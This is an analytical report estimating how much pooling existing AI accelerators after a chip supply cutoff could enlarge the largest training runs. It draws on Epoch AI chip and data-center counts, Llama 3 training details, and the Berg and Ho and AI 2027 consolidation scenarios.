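# Pooling Existing AI Accelerators into Larger Training Clusters after a Chip Supply Cutoff

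## What it would mean to pool existing accelerators

AI accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic behind machine learning. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs; others include Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Developers train their largest models by running many thousands of these chips together for weeks or months, and they have made the models bigger largely by buying more and faster chips. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that the computing used to train a frontier language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If those deliveries stopped, could the largest training runs keep growing?

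Suppose that no new accelerators arrive anywhere for a year or more, and that those already running in data centers keep running. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and three companies dominate the memory that goes with them, according to the Center for a New American Security's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). If TSMC's plants stopped, other chipmakers could not replace the lost output in the period considered here, because a new factory takes two to four years to build.

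Many chips would still be available after a cutoff. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI estimated the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, where one H100e is the peak speed of a single Nvidia H100. Epoch AI judges that most AI computing probably does not go to frontier AI. Pooling means putting more of that stock to work on one training run. The gain from pooling is the computing power of the pooled chips divided by that of the largest run possible without pooling. A developer that could already train on 500,000 H100e and brings in another 500,000 has a gain of two. The developer could also get a bigger model by running its biggest cluster for longer, but that is not pooling because it adds no chips to the run.

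### What happens during a training run

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one large training run in unusual detail, which makes it a good example. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, the short fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

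Most of the computing went into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token. The chips run a batch of text, about 16 million tokens in Meta's case, through the model to get predictions. They then work backward from the errors to calculate which way and how far to adjust each of the 405 billion parameters. The chips apply these adjustments, called the gradient, before starting the next batch. At 16 million tokens a batch, training on 15.6 trillion tokens takes just under a million updates.

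Training updates have to happen in order because each one starts from the weights the previous one produced. More chips can therefore speed up a run only by sharing the work within each update. Developers can enlarge the batch to use the extra chips, but past a point called the critical batch size, the additional data does little to improve each update.

Post-training follows pretraining, and for recent models it includes a good deal of reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to problems (rollouts), a checker or another model scores them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Generating rollouts is inference, meaning running a trained model. The chips that do this send back text and scores, which are much smaller than a gradient, and occasionally need a fresh copy of the weights. The training step works much like pretraining, with the same heavy exchange of data between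 chips.

Estimates of "training compute" usually leave out some of the compute a developer uses to build a model. Epoch AI counts only the final run, not the experiments that lead up to it. Those experiments also occupy accelerators, and a developer under a cutoff could cancel some of them.

### How the chips divide the work, and why they wait

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. At 16 bits per weight, the largest Llama 3 model's weights alone would take up about 810 gigabytes, not counting working data. So Meta had to split the model across H100s, which it did in two ways, and then made many copies of the split model.

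- **Tensor parallelism** cuts up the individual layers. Eight GPUs each did part of every multiplication and then combined their partial results, and they had to do this again at each layer.
- **Pipeline parallelism** gives consecutive layers to different chips, like stations on an assembly line. Meta used 16 stages. A stage passes its output to the next one and otherwise keeps to itself, though it sits idle whenever the stage before it runs late.
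- **Data parallelism** gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and its own share of the batch. Once per update the groups combine their gradients, an exchange that engineers call an AllReduce, as *The Life of a Token* (2026) sets out.

Each copy of the model used 128 GPUs (8 × 16). Meta ran 128 copies during the main stage, using 16,384 GPUs in total.

Tensor parallelism needs by far the fastest links. Meta kept it inside single servers, where Nvidia's NVLink connects eight GPUs, and *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this common practice. Meta put pipeline parallelism at the next level and data parallelism outermost, because data parallelism tolerates delay best. A chip can fetch weights and send gradients in the background while it computes. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar division for training across data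 centers. It rules out running tensor parallelism between them, along with expert parallelism, which many newer models use to spread their specialized sub-networks over different chips. It keeps pipeline and data parallelism as candidates.

Llama 3 gives a rough idea of how much data the links must carry. Meta combined gradients at 32 bits per number, so each copy of the model produced about 1.6 terabytes of gradients per update, or 13 gigabytes for each of the copy's 128 GPUs. At Meta's reported speed, one update took about six seconds. The table shows how four kinds of connection described by Chen and colleagues would handle those 13 gigabytes, on the generous assumption that every GPU has its own link.

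| Connection | Speed | Delay | Time to send 13 GB once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings on one campus | 800 Gb/s per port | up to 10 microseconds | 0.13 s |
| Campuses up to about 40 km apart | 200 Gb/s per port | 10–200 microseconds | 0.5 s |
| Rented machines in one cloud region | about 11 Gb/s | about 1 millisecond | 9 s |
| Rented machines in different regions | 1.4–5 Gb/s | 30–100 milliseconds | 20–72 s |

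The campus figures are calculated from the best equipment on sale, while the cloud figures are measured. With dedicated fiber, the exchange easily finishes within a six-second update. Over ordinary cloud connections, it takes longer than the computing, so a developer would have to send less data or send it less often.

In standard practice, no group of chips can begin the next update until every group has delivered its gradient, so the slowest chip, called a straggler, holds up all the others even if the links between them are fast. In one communication group examined in *Efficient AllReduce with Stragglers* (2025), the same GPU came last in 98 percent of iterations.

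Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, measured how much stragglers slowed training on a working cluster. They took 3,079 pretraining jobs that ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, ran in early 2024 on at least 128 GPUs each, and simulated how long each job would have taken without stragglers. Stragglers made 42.5 percent of the jobs at least 10 percent slower, and the worst-affected jobs wasted 45 percent of their computing. Faulty machines caused little of the slowdown. More often, the software had divided the work unevenly between pipeline stages, or some chips had received longer texts than others. ByteDance gives each job GPUs of a single type, so these losses arose on uniform hardware. In a pool of old and new chips, the chips would also differ in speed, and splitting the work evenly would leave the new ones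 idle while the old ones finished.

Breakdowns also become more frequent as clusters grow. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and a single failed GPU could force the whole job to restart. At the same rate per chip, a run on a million H100s would be interrupted every three minutes. Meta still spent over 90 percent of the elapsed time on useful training, but a run sixty times larger would need to keep going when individual parts failed.

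### How much computing a run gets

One formula covers most of the calculations about pooling:

**total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time**

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run actually uses, after all the waiting. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Take a million H100e at 30 percent utilization for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

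10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and lists it as the largest known training run. The pooled run would be roughly five times as large.

The formula gives a close estimate for a training run with published numbers. Meta's 16,384 GPUs each sustained about 400 trillion FLOP per second, and the run took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing that total by the GPUs' combined speed gives 67 days. Epoch AI reports 72 days, and interruptions could account for most of the difference.

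Grok 4 is a less reliable yardstick, so "five times Grok 4" gives only a rough sense of scale. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and warns that both this and the FLOP figure rest on vague public statements from xAI. Together, the two figures imply a utilization of about 56 percent at 16 bits, well above the 38 to 43 percent that Meta achieved. Either xAI did part of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's peak speed, or one of the estimates is off.

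A total of 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP is 68 times the compute used to train Llama 3. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, a rule that *MLSYSIM* (2026) also applies in its modeling. If a developer increased the model and the data in equal proportion, each could be about eight times larger than Llama 3's, or some 3.3 trillion parameters and 130 trillion tokens.

The 30 percent utilization figure is an assumption, set below Meta's results to allow for efficiency lost in pooling. Effective computing power depends on utilization as much as on chip count, so a developer that doubles its chips but sees utilization drop from 40 percent to 20 has no more of it than before.

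After a cutoff, developers can still increase training compute by running their chips for longer. By Epoch AI's estimate, longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Developers normally avoid very long runs because better chips and methods overtake them before they finish. A cutoff removes the prospect of better chips, but methods can still improve. Epoch expected in 2024 that runs would approach the long end of its two-to-nine-month range if progress in both hardware and software stalled. Running for 200 days instead of 100 doubles the total FLOP on any set of chips, pooled or not, so it doesn't change the proportional gain from pooling.

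### Three ways to pool

**Reassigning chips within a site** means taking accelerators off other work and adding them to the training run. The chips don't have to move, and they already have power. But much of the work they were doing earns money or fulfills a contract. According to CNAS, developers who run short of computing already face a choice between tighter limits on customers, higher prices, less research and smaller training runs. The site's network can also be an obstacle, since one campus may hold several clusters of different ages that nobody designed to work as one. Even Meta's purpose-built cluster of 24,000 GPUs in a single building had full-speed connections only within pods of 3,072. Between pods, the network could carry a seventh of the traffic that the GPUs could generate.

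**Linking sites by fiber** joins clusters over a distance without moving the chips. The main advantage is that each site keeps its own power supply and cooling. The drawback is that connections between sites are longer and slower, and the run is also limited by the critical batch size if the extra sites only add more copies of the model. Researchers disagree about the best way to divide the work. Epoch's 2024 analysis uses data parallelism, in which each site processes part of every batch and shares gradients at the end. Chen and colleagues generally prefer to put different layers in different data centers. Both approaches need switches and optical transceivers, the plug-in parts that turn electrical signals into light and back. A cutoff might affect the supply of these too, since CNAS notes that networking chips come from the same kind of advanced wafers as AI chips.

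**Moving chips into one site** removes the distance between them. Crews take servers out of smaller data centers and install them beside a large cluster, where fast links can connect them. The receiving site needs room, cooling and, above all, electricity. Epoch estimated in 2024 that an H100 draws 1,700 watts at peak, including its share of networking and cooling. At that rate, a million H100s in one place would need 1.7 gigawatts, compared with 27 megawatts for Meta's Llama 3 cluster. The chips also do no work while they are in transit or waiting to be connected. If they are out of service for two months of a year-long cutoff, they lose a sixth of the computing they could have done.

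A developer could combine these methods. It might clear customer work from two large campuses, connect them by fiber, and truck in accelerators only from clusters too small or too remote to justify a fiber link.

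## Counts of the installed stock and how much sits in the largest clusters

How much pooling could add depends on how many accelerators exist, who controls them and how many are already in large clusters. Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips. Chipmakers rarely publish unit sales, and cloud companies seldom disclose what they have installed or for whom. The most complete public estimates are Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* and its companion datasets on owners, users and data centers.

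### From revenue to chips

Nvidia made most of the installed chips. Epoch AI estimates the number sold by splitting Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue among chip models, based on management's comments to investors, and dividing each part by an estimated average price. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from AI computing products. Roughly 80 percent came from the H100 and H200, the Hopper generation, which sold that year for about $28,200 each. That works out to 2.9 million chips, close to the 2.7 million that Epoch AI gives for Hopper sales in 2024.

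Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put shipments outside China through October 2025 at four million Hopper chips and three million of the next generation, Blackwell. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. By Nvidia's specifications, a Blackwell chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so using Huang's numbers instead would add a little under a million H100e to the total. Epoch may have attributed some revenue to the wrong generation or assumed too high a price for Blackwell chips.

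There is less evidence for the counts of other makers' chips. Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it has, so Epoch estimates what Google pays Broadcom, which supplies them, and divides by a price estimated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, Epoch combines outside analysts' estimates. Epoch is least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium, for which it has one company disclosure, a minimum count based on some large data centers, and little analyst coverage. For most of the 90 percent intervals in *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

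Epoch's dataset counts delivered chips, some of which may not be running yet. Nvidia books a sale when the hardware reaches its immediate customer, which can be a company that assembles servers for someone else. Epoch also doesn't subtract retired chips, but that error is probably small because shipments from the last two years make up a large majority of the total.

### Twenty million sold, fewer running

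Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to install, only those sold by the end of September were running at year-end, or about 16 million H100e. If they take two quarters, the figure is about 12 million.

Some evidence supports the shorter delay. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and happened "within weeks" by the end of that year. But CoreWeave counts from when hardware arrives at its data centers, so its figures exclude the time servers spend with an assembler. Sixteen million is the better guess, though it could still be somewhat high. Stanford's figure of 17.1 million, quoted earlier, falls between Epoch's counts of chips running and chips sold.

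The gap of four to eight million H100e matters in a cutoff because owners could keep installing chips they had already received, so the running stock could grow for months after the last delivery.

Epoch's records of individual data centers allow a rough estimate for late 2026. At the end of November, Epoch AI was tracking 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. The five with the most computing power had 4.85 million H100e on 4.42 gigawatts, or 1.1 million per gigawatt. At the same ratio, all 99 sites would hold about 17.2 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that the tracked sites contain 46 percent of the world's running AI computing power, so:

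17.2 million ÷ 0.46 ≈ 37 million H100e

The interval around that 46 percent runs from 30 to 79 percent, which would put the stock between 22 and 57 million. The central figure of 37 million is probably somewhat high, since smaller sites with older chips get less computing out of each gigawatt. The stock sold tripled in 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI forecast growth of two to three times for the year. The central figure fits that forecast, since going from 16 million to 37 million is a rise of 2.3 times in eleven months.

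### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the stock at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about five million H100e, a quarter of the world total, including nearly four million in TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Meta had about 2.3 million. That leaves roughly 6.9 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle combined.

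The companies' combined share is more certain than the split between them. Nvidia regularly tells investors that the large cloud providers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's spending on buildings and equipment. The check works fairly well for Microsoft and Meta but poorly for Google and Amazon, which also spend heavily on chips of their own design. Analysts have published little about Oracle.

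The companies that own the chips have rented many of them out. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they use, which is why Epoch keeps a separate dataset on users. These are its estimates for the end of 2025, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026):

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
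| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The OpenAI figure is based on the company's statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity. Epoch converts that capacity into a number of chips by assuming a mix of Nvidia models. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported $16 billion spending on cloud computing in 2025, gives about the same number. The Google and Meta figures are less certain because outsiders have to guess how much of each company's hardware its AI lab gets.

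The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38 percent of the running stock if 16 million were running, but 51 percent if only 12 million were. Epoch's view that the five together probably had less than half of the stock therefore depends on chips having been installed fairly quickly.

Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the other half or more. It suggests that this share goes to smaller developers, companies that serve openly available models, and non-language systems such as image generators. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and ads people see, use a large share of the chips at some companies. They used about half of Meta's chips, according to third-party estimates from mid-2025. Google says that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business. A developer that wanted to pool more chips than its own would mostly have to take them from uses like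 these.

### Chip generations, and what H100e leaves out

By October 2025, Nvidia had sold fewer Blackwell chips than Hoppers, but the Blackwells had more total computing power. Epoch AI counts 2.54 million Blackwells, which at 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e) each come to 6.4 million H100e, compared with 4.3 million for the Hoppers. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported that the newest Blackwell model, the B300, made up most of the computing power Nvidia was selling. The H100 had fallen below a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

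Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) gives a very different picture. It counts the chips in individual clusters, using public disclosures and outside estimates. In July 2026 it found 460,904 Hopper chips deployed and only about 120,000 Blackwells, with far more Blackwells on order or being installed. Its Hopper count is about a ninth of the number Nvidia had sold. Because the index misses most of the world's chips, it can't show which generation dominates, although it calls Hopper "the installed base." It is more useful as evidence that announced chips may not be deployed yet, since under 5 percent of the Blackwell systems it tracks that combine GPUs with Nvidia's own processors were in place.

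Counting chips in H100e makes these generations look easier to add together than they are. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion, which is about twice the H100's 16-bit speed. The 8-bit operations can be on decimal numbers or whole numbers, whichever the chip supports. The A100, Nvidia's leading chip before the H100, handles only whole numbers at 8 bits. Nvidia rates it at 624 trillion of these operations per second, or 0.32 H100e.

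Training needs decimal numbers, which the A100 has to process in 16 bits, at a peak of 312 trillion operations per second. In a run that uses 8-bit decimals on its H100s, an A100 therefore adds 0.16 of an H100, half its official rating. If the whole run uses 16 bits, the official rating is about right. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit decimals, so the lower figure is usually the relevant one. H100e also leaves out memory and network links, which help determine how much of its peak speed a chip can reach. Epoch AI similarly cautions that Huawei's chips may not match their rated speed in practice.

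The A100 overstatement has little effect on the world total. Nvidia earned $11.3 billion from AI computing products in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023. Even if all of it came from A100s at about $12,000 each, that would be roughly 940,000 chips. They would count as 300,000 H100e, or 2 percent of the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025. The overstatement matters much more to a developer that plans to fill a pool with old chips.

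### Countries

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power sold by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That share excludes chips smuggled past US export controls and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch cites an estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled in 2024, which is significant for China but small compared with the millions of chips that American companies own.

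Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't record where the chips are, which can't be inferred from ownership alone. An older Epoch database of individual GPU clusters does record location. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* added up the capacity of the 482 clusters with a confirmed location and speed, and found 77.6 percent of it in the United States and 10.8 percent in China. Those shares are a weak guide to the current stock because the list is partial and goes back to 2010. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can use many of these machines remotely, so a cluster's location doesn't establish who uses it.

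The largest known Chinese sites are small by American standards. Epoch AI estimated Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei at 130,000 H100 equivalents in January 2026. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing power of the largest American site, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### The largest sites

Epoch AI finds large data centers through news reports, permits and satellite images. When it doesn't know which chips a site contains, it uses the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much heat the site can shed, and therefore how much power it uses. It then infers the likely chips from the owner's recent purchases. For one Google building in Omaha, this method gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. For Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it gave an impossible 1.5 gigawatts because Epoch had mistaken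 one kind of cooler for another. Epoch estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80 percent of the time.

Two Epoch AI articles give different sizes for the largest site at the end of 2025, Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts it at about 300,000 H100e, less than 2 percent of a stock of 15.7 million. The May 2026 article puts it at about 500,000. Epoch AI's dated records explain most of the difference, since they list the campus at 300,000 in October and 470,000 from December 23. The first article, published on December 29, almost certainly used the older figure, while the second rounded up the newer one. By the newer record, the campus had 2.9 percent of the 16 million H100e then running.

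The same records make it possible to follow the largest sites over time:

| Date | Running stock (H100e) | Largest site | Top five sites | Top ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 16 million | 0.47 million (2.9%) | 1.65 million (10%) | 2.60 million (16%) |
| End of March 2026 | 20.2 million | 0.69 million (3.4%) | 2.11 million (10%) | 3.27 million (16%) |
| End of November 2026 | about 37 million | 1.48 million (4%) | 4.85 million (13%) | 7–8 million (about 20%) |

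The March row is the most reliable because the site figures and the total are close in date. New Carlisle led with 690,000 H100e, followed by Meta's Prometheus in Ohio (490,000), Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta (370,000) and SpaceXAI's two Colossus sites in Memphis (280,000 each). These five sum to 2.11 million. The next five sites had 280,000, 250,000 and, for the last three, 210,000 each, which brings the top ten to 3.27 million. *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch's note on its method, provides the total by treating the 20.2 million H100e sold through 2025 as the stock running three months later.

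For November, Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100e, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 1,019,000, New Carlisle at 818,000, Prometheus at 770,000 and Fairwater Atlanta at 769,000. Together they hold 4.85 million, or 13 percent of the estimated installed stock of 37 million. Because the estimate of the stock is uncertain, the share could be from 8 to 22 percent. Google's campus in Pryor, Oklahoma, is probably sixth with 637,000. The range for the top ten is based on Epoch's June records and projections for the next four sites and on the most those sites could hold without overtaking Pryor.

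These records change quickly. Three days before the November list, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100e and ranked Prometheus outside the top five. Still, in all three rows of the table, most of the stock sits outside the ten largest sites. Epoch probably hasn't missed many very large sites, since it searches for the biggest data centers first.

The largest site's share of the stock has also changed slowly, because sites and stock have grown at similar rates. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth per year, while the stock tripled in 2025. In late 2026, the world's running accelerators added up to about 25 times the largest site.

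### Sites, clusters and what each developer already has together

A site in Epoch AI's records is a group of buildings with a common owner or operator, usually less than 10 kilometers apart. Epoch AI notes that the buildings "may or may not be networked together." Without a fast network between them, they are not one cluster, so Colossus 2's 1.48 million H100e is an upper limit on the size of its largest cluster. Several customers may also share a site. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. Even a site with a single user can run many jobs at once, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

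The boundary can also be too narrow. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports a ranking that counts Google's campuses around Columbus, Ohio, as one cluster. Epoch lists two of them separately, at 140,000 and 210,000 H100e in March 2026. Together they would have ranked fourth in the world. If a developer already trains across neighboring campuses, it has some of the gain from pooling before any cutoff begins.

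How much a single developer could gain from pooling depends on how much of its computing power is already at its largest site. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI had about 46 percent of its computing power at Colossus 2 and nearly as much at Colossus 1, which it has since rented to Anthropic. Anthropic had up to 39 percent of its computing power at New Carlisle. If either company had linked everything it used, it would have had at most 2.2 to 2.5 times the computing power of its largest site. OpenAI's largest site, Fairwater Atlanta, which it shared with Microsoft, held no more than 21 percent of OpenAI's total. Google's chips were the most spread out. Its largest tracked site had 210,000 H100e, about an eighth of what DeepMind used.

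## Calculations of how far pooling could raise the largest training run

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated that the US government could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 if it took control of private companies' AI chips and spent as much on new ones as it spent on the Apollo program. That is about 500 times the largest run known when they wrote. Most of the chips in that estimate had not yet been made. They estimated that merging existing resources alone would give a four- to fivefold gain, equivalent to about a year of normal growth.

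### New chips and merged chips

Berg and Ho reached their large number in two ways, one of which starts from spending on the Apollo program. At its peak, the program took 0.8 percent of US GDP, which would be about $244 billion a year today. They assumed three years of spending at that level, with 80 percent going to hardware and computing power per dollar growing 1.3-fold each year. A 100-day training run on that hardware, at 40 percent utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, would total 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

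The other calculation starts from chips. Berg and Ho valued the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion after depreciation and projected further purchases averaging $230 billion a year. Together these came to about 27 million H100e, which would perform 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days at the same utilization and precision. That matches the headline figure, although Berg and Ho give 3 × 10²⁹ at this step without showing the working. If these purchases also ran for three years, the hardware that existed in mid-2025 made up only an eighth of the total cost.

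They recognize that a war over Taiwan might prompt a national project but could also stop Nvidia from supplying the chips.

The estimate for merging alone appears in a note, without a derivation. It assumes that a national project would put the same fraction of its chips into its largest run as the leading company does now. A fourfold to fivefold gain therefore implies that the leading company had 20 to 25 percent of the chips in the merged pool. A national project that canceled other work to free chips for training could gain more, and one that couldn't connect its sites would gain less.

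Companies have since bought much of the hardware that Berg and Ho projected. If the five largest American owners still hold 71 percent of the world's stock, they have about 26 million H100e in late 2026, almost as many as Berg and Ho expected for late 2027. Because the size of the world's stock is uncertain, their share could be anywhere from 16 to 40 million. A government that faced a cutoff now could in principle attempt a run near 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP without buying more hardware, but it would have to take nearly every chip these companies own.

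### What AI 2027 assumes about consolidation

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published AI 2027, a fictional scenario of AI development, in April 2025. In the scenario, the White House draws up a plan in August 2027 to take the data centers of trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain, the leading American developer. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent, a 2.5-fold increase.

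In the scenario, American companies have 70 percent of the world total and the plan pools 50 percent, which leaves out two-sevenths of what they have. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in their notes that some chips sit in small clusters, some do critical work, and others would be too hard to gather or secure. They also assume that company leaders cooperate, accept token payments and don't sue. They expect "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the leaders resist. The 50 percent is Kokotajlo and Lifland's judgment and isn't based on a count of clusters, but it is one of the few published attempts to estimate what share of existing chips a government could use.

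The scenario also assumes that OpenBrain's campuses, though spread across the country, are linked by enough fiber to work almost as if they were next door to each other. OpenBrain can therefore already train on more than one site before the government gets involved, which is one reason the gain is so small.

The other reason is timing, because leading developers are already concentrating chips through ordinary purchases and rentals, and the longer they do so, the less a forced merger can add. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, projects that the leading company's share of the world's computing power will rise from about 5 percent in 2024 to 20 percent by the end of 2027. In that projection, the world's stock grows 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share grows 1.5-fold, so the company's computing power grows 3.4-fold a year. A pool with half the world's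 chips would have ten times the leading company's computing power at the start of that period and 2.5 times at the end.

China consolidates earlier in the scenario. By mid-2026, a group of companies led by DeepCent uses almost half of the country's AI computing power. The rest runs recommendation systems and other services, or sits in clusters too small and scattered to be useful. The companies share only ideas at first, but later divide up the work, so that one campus might pretrain a model while a second produces synthetic data and a third runs experiments. This frees the pretraining campus from other jobs but doesn't combine the campuses into one cluster.

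In the scenario, China also builds a giant data center beside a nuclear plant. By February 2027 the site holds two million H100e, or 40 percent of the country's computing power. Nearly all of this comes from new chips, because China's stock doubles from about 2.5 million to five million H100e in a year and 80 percent of the additions, about two million, go to the site. Under a cutoff, China would have to fill the site by moving chips from elsewhere.

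Kokotajlo and Lifland expect mixed chips to cause trouble too. In their scenario, DeepCent's training code is slower and fails more often because it has to run on several makers' hardware, some of it without Nvidia's software. A stolen AI model fixes most of this within a month or so. That is a guess about what a future AI could do, so it is weak evidence of how well engineers could combine such chips today.

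### Three cases with newer counts

With the counts of chips and sites, it is possible to work out the gain for pools of different sizes. A gain can then be expressed as the number of years of normal growth that would have produced it. At Epoch AI's rate of fivefold a year:

**years = log(gain) ÷ log(5)**

| Pool | Baseline | Gain | Years at 5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| World's stock | A site with 2% of it | 50 | 2.4 |
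| World's stock, late 2026 | Largest site (4%) | 25 | 2.0 |
| One owner's 5 million H100e | Its largest site (300,000–500,000) | 10–17 | 1.4–1.8 |
| Half of that owner's chips | Its largest site (300,000–500,000) | 5–8 | 1.0–1.3 |
| US pool with half the world's stock, late 2026 | Largest site | 12.5 | 1.6 |
| US pool with half the world's stock, end of 2025 | All the chips OpenAI used | 4.6 | 0.9 |

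Pooling **the whole stock** of AI chips sets the upper limit on the gain. That limit is a factor of 50 using Epoch AI's older figure for the largest site, or 25 using the site's late-2026 share of about 4 percent of the stock. No plausible pool would come close to either number, because that would require American and Chinese owners to work together and every other use of AI chips to stop.

**One large owner** could pool its chips without anyone else's permission. Google is the clearest example, with five million H100e at the end of 2025. Its two campuses near Columbus had a combined 350,000 the following March, so a reasonable estimate of what it could use without further pooling is 300,000 to 500,000. If Google kept serving its cloud customers, who take about half of its machine-learning computing, pooling the rest would increase that by a factor of five to eight. This range still looks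 reasonable for late 2026. If Google still has a quarter of the world's stock, it owns about nine million H100e, which is 14 to 15 times as many as its largest site has, or about seven times if only half are available.

Few other developers have this option. If SpaceXAI and Anthropic linked all the accelerators they used, their largest training runs would be at most 2.2 to 2.5 times as large, which is equivalent to only about half a year of growth.

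The size of a **national pool** depends on how many chips the government could use. The table assumes 50 percent of world computing power, the figure from AI 2027, which is 18.5 million H100e in late 2026. A single company could probably commit less. Epoch AI guessed in 2024 that the company with the most capacity might have a third of the power available to AI data centers and devote 80 percent of that to one training run, or 26 percent of the total. A pool with 26 percent of the late-2026 stock would have 6.5 times the computing power of the largest site.

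China's gain would be similar, but from a much smaller base. Its companies owned roughly one million H100e at the end of 2025. Pooling all of them would give about eight times the computing power of Alibaba's site in Zhangbei. Pooling half would give about four times that site's computing power, roughly what Amazon already had at New Carlisle. AI 2027 puts China's share of the world total at around 12 percent instead of 5, partly because it includes smuggled chips.

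The conversion into years depends on the growth rate. Epoch AI used fourfold annual growth in its 2024 analysis. At that rate, a fivefold gain equals 1.2 years of growth instead of one, and a 50-fold gain equals 2.8 years instead of 2.4. The choice of baseline has a much larger effect.

### The uncertain baseline

The US pool in the table has a gain of 12.5 over the largest site and 4.6 over all the chips OpenAI used. The second figure agrees with Berg and Ho. The right comparison depends on whether the leading developer can already train one model across its sites.

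Dean estimates that OpenAI used 250,000 H100s on average in 2024 but could train on only about 100,000 of them together, because it rented from at least three providers and its data centers weren't connected well enough. Linking all its chips would have made its largest training cluster 2.5 times as large. Dean also expects leading companies to spread their largest runs over two or three data centers in later years, and each site they add leaves less to gain from pooling.

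There are no public estimates of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026, so outsiders can't check how much pooling would add to the largest current run. The chips at Colossus 2 could do 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 30 percent utilization, nearly eight times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run. A pool that could do 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would allow a run 40 times as large as Grok 4's. If a developer can already use all of Colossus 2 for one run, the pool would allow a run only about five times as large as that.

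Estimates of each developer's total computing power aren't enough to calculate how far pooling could raise the largest training run, because they don't show how many of the chips work on the same run. Dean guesses that training runs take about 40 percent of a leading company's computing, but he labels that part of his forecast exploratory. Clearing other work from the same chips could make the largest run up to 2.5 times as large if the true share is 40 percent, or up to five times as large if it is 20 percent.

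### One step up, or a longer run

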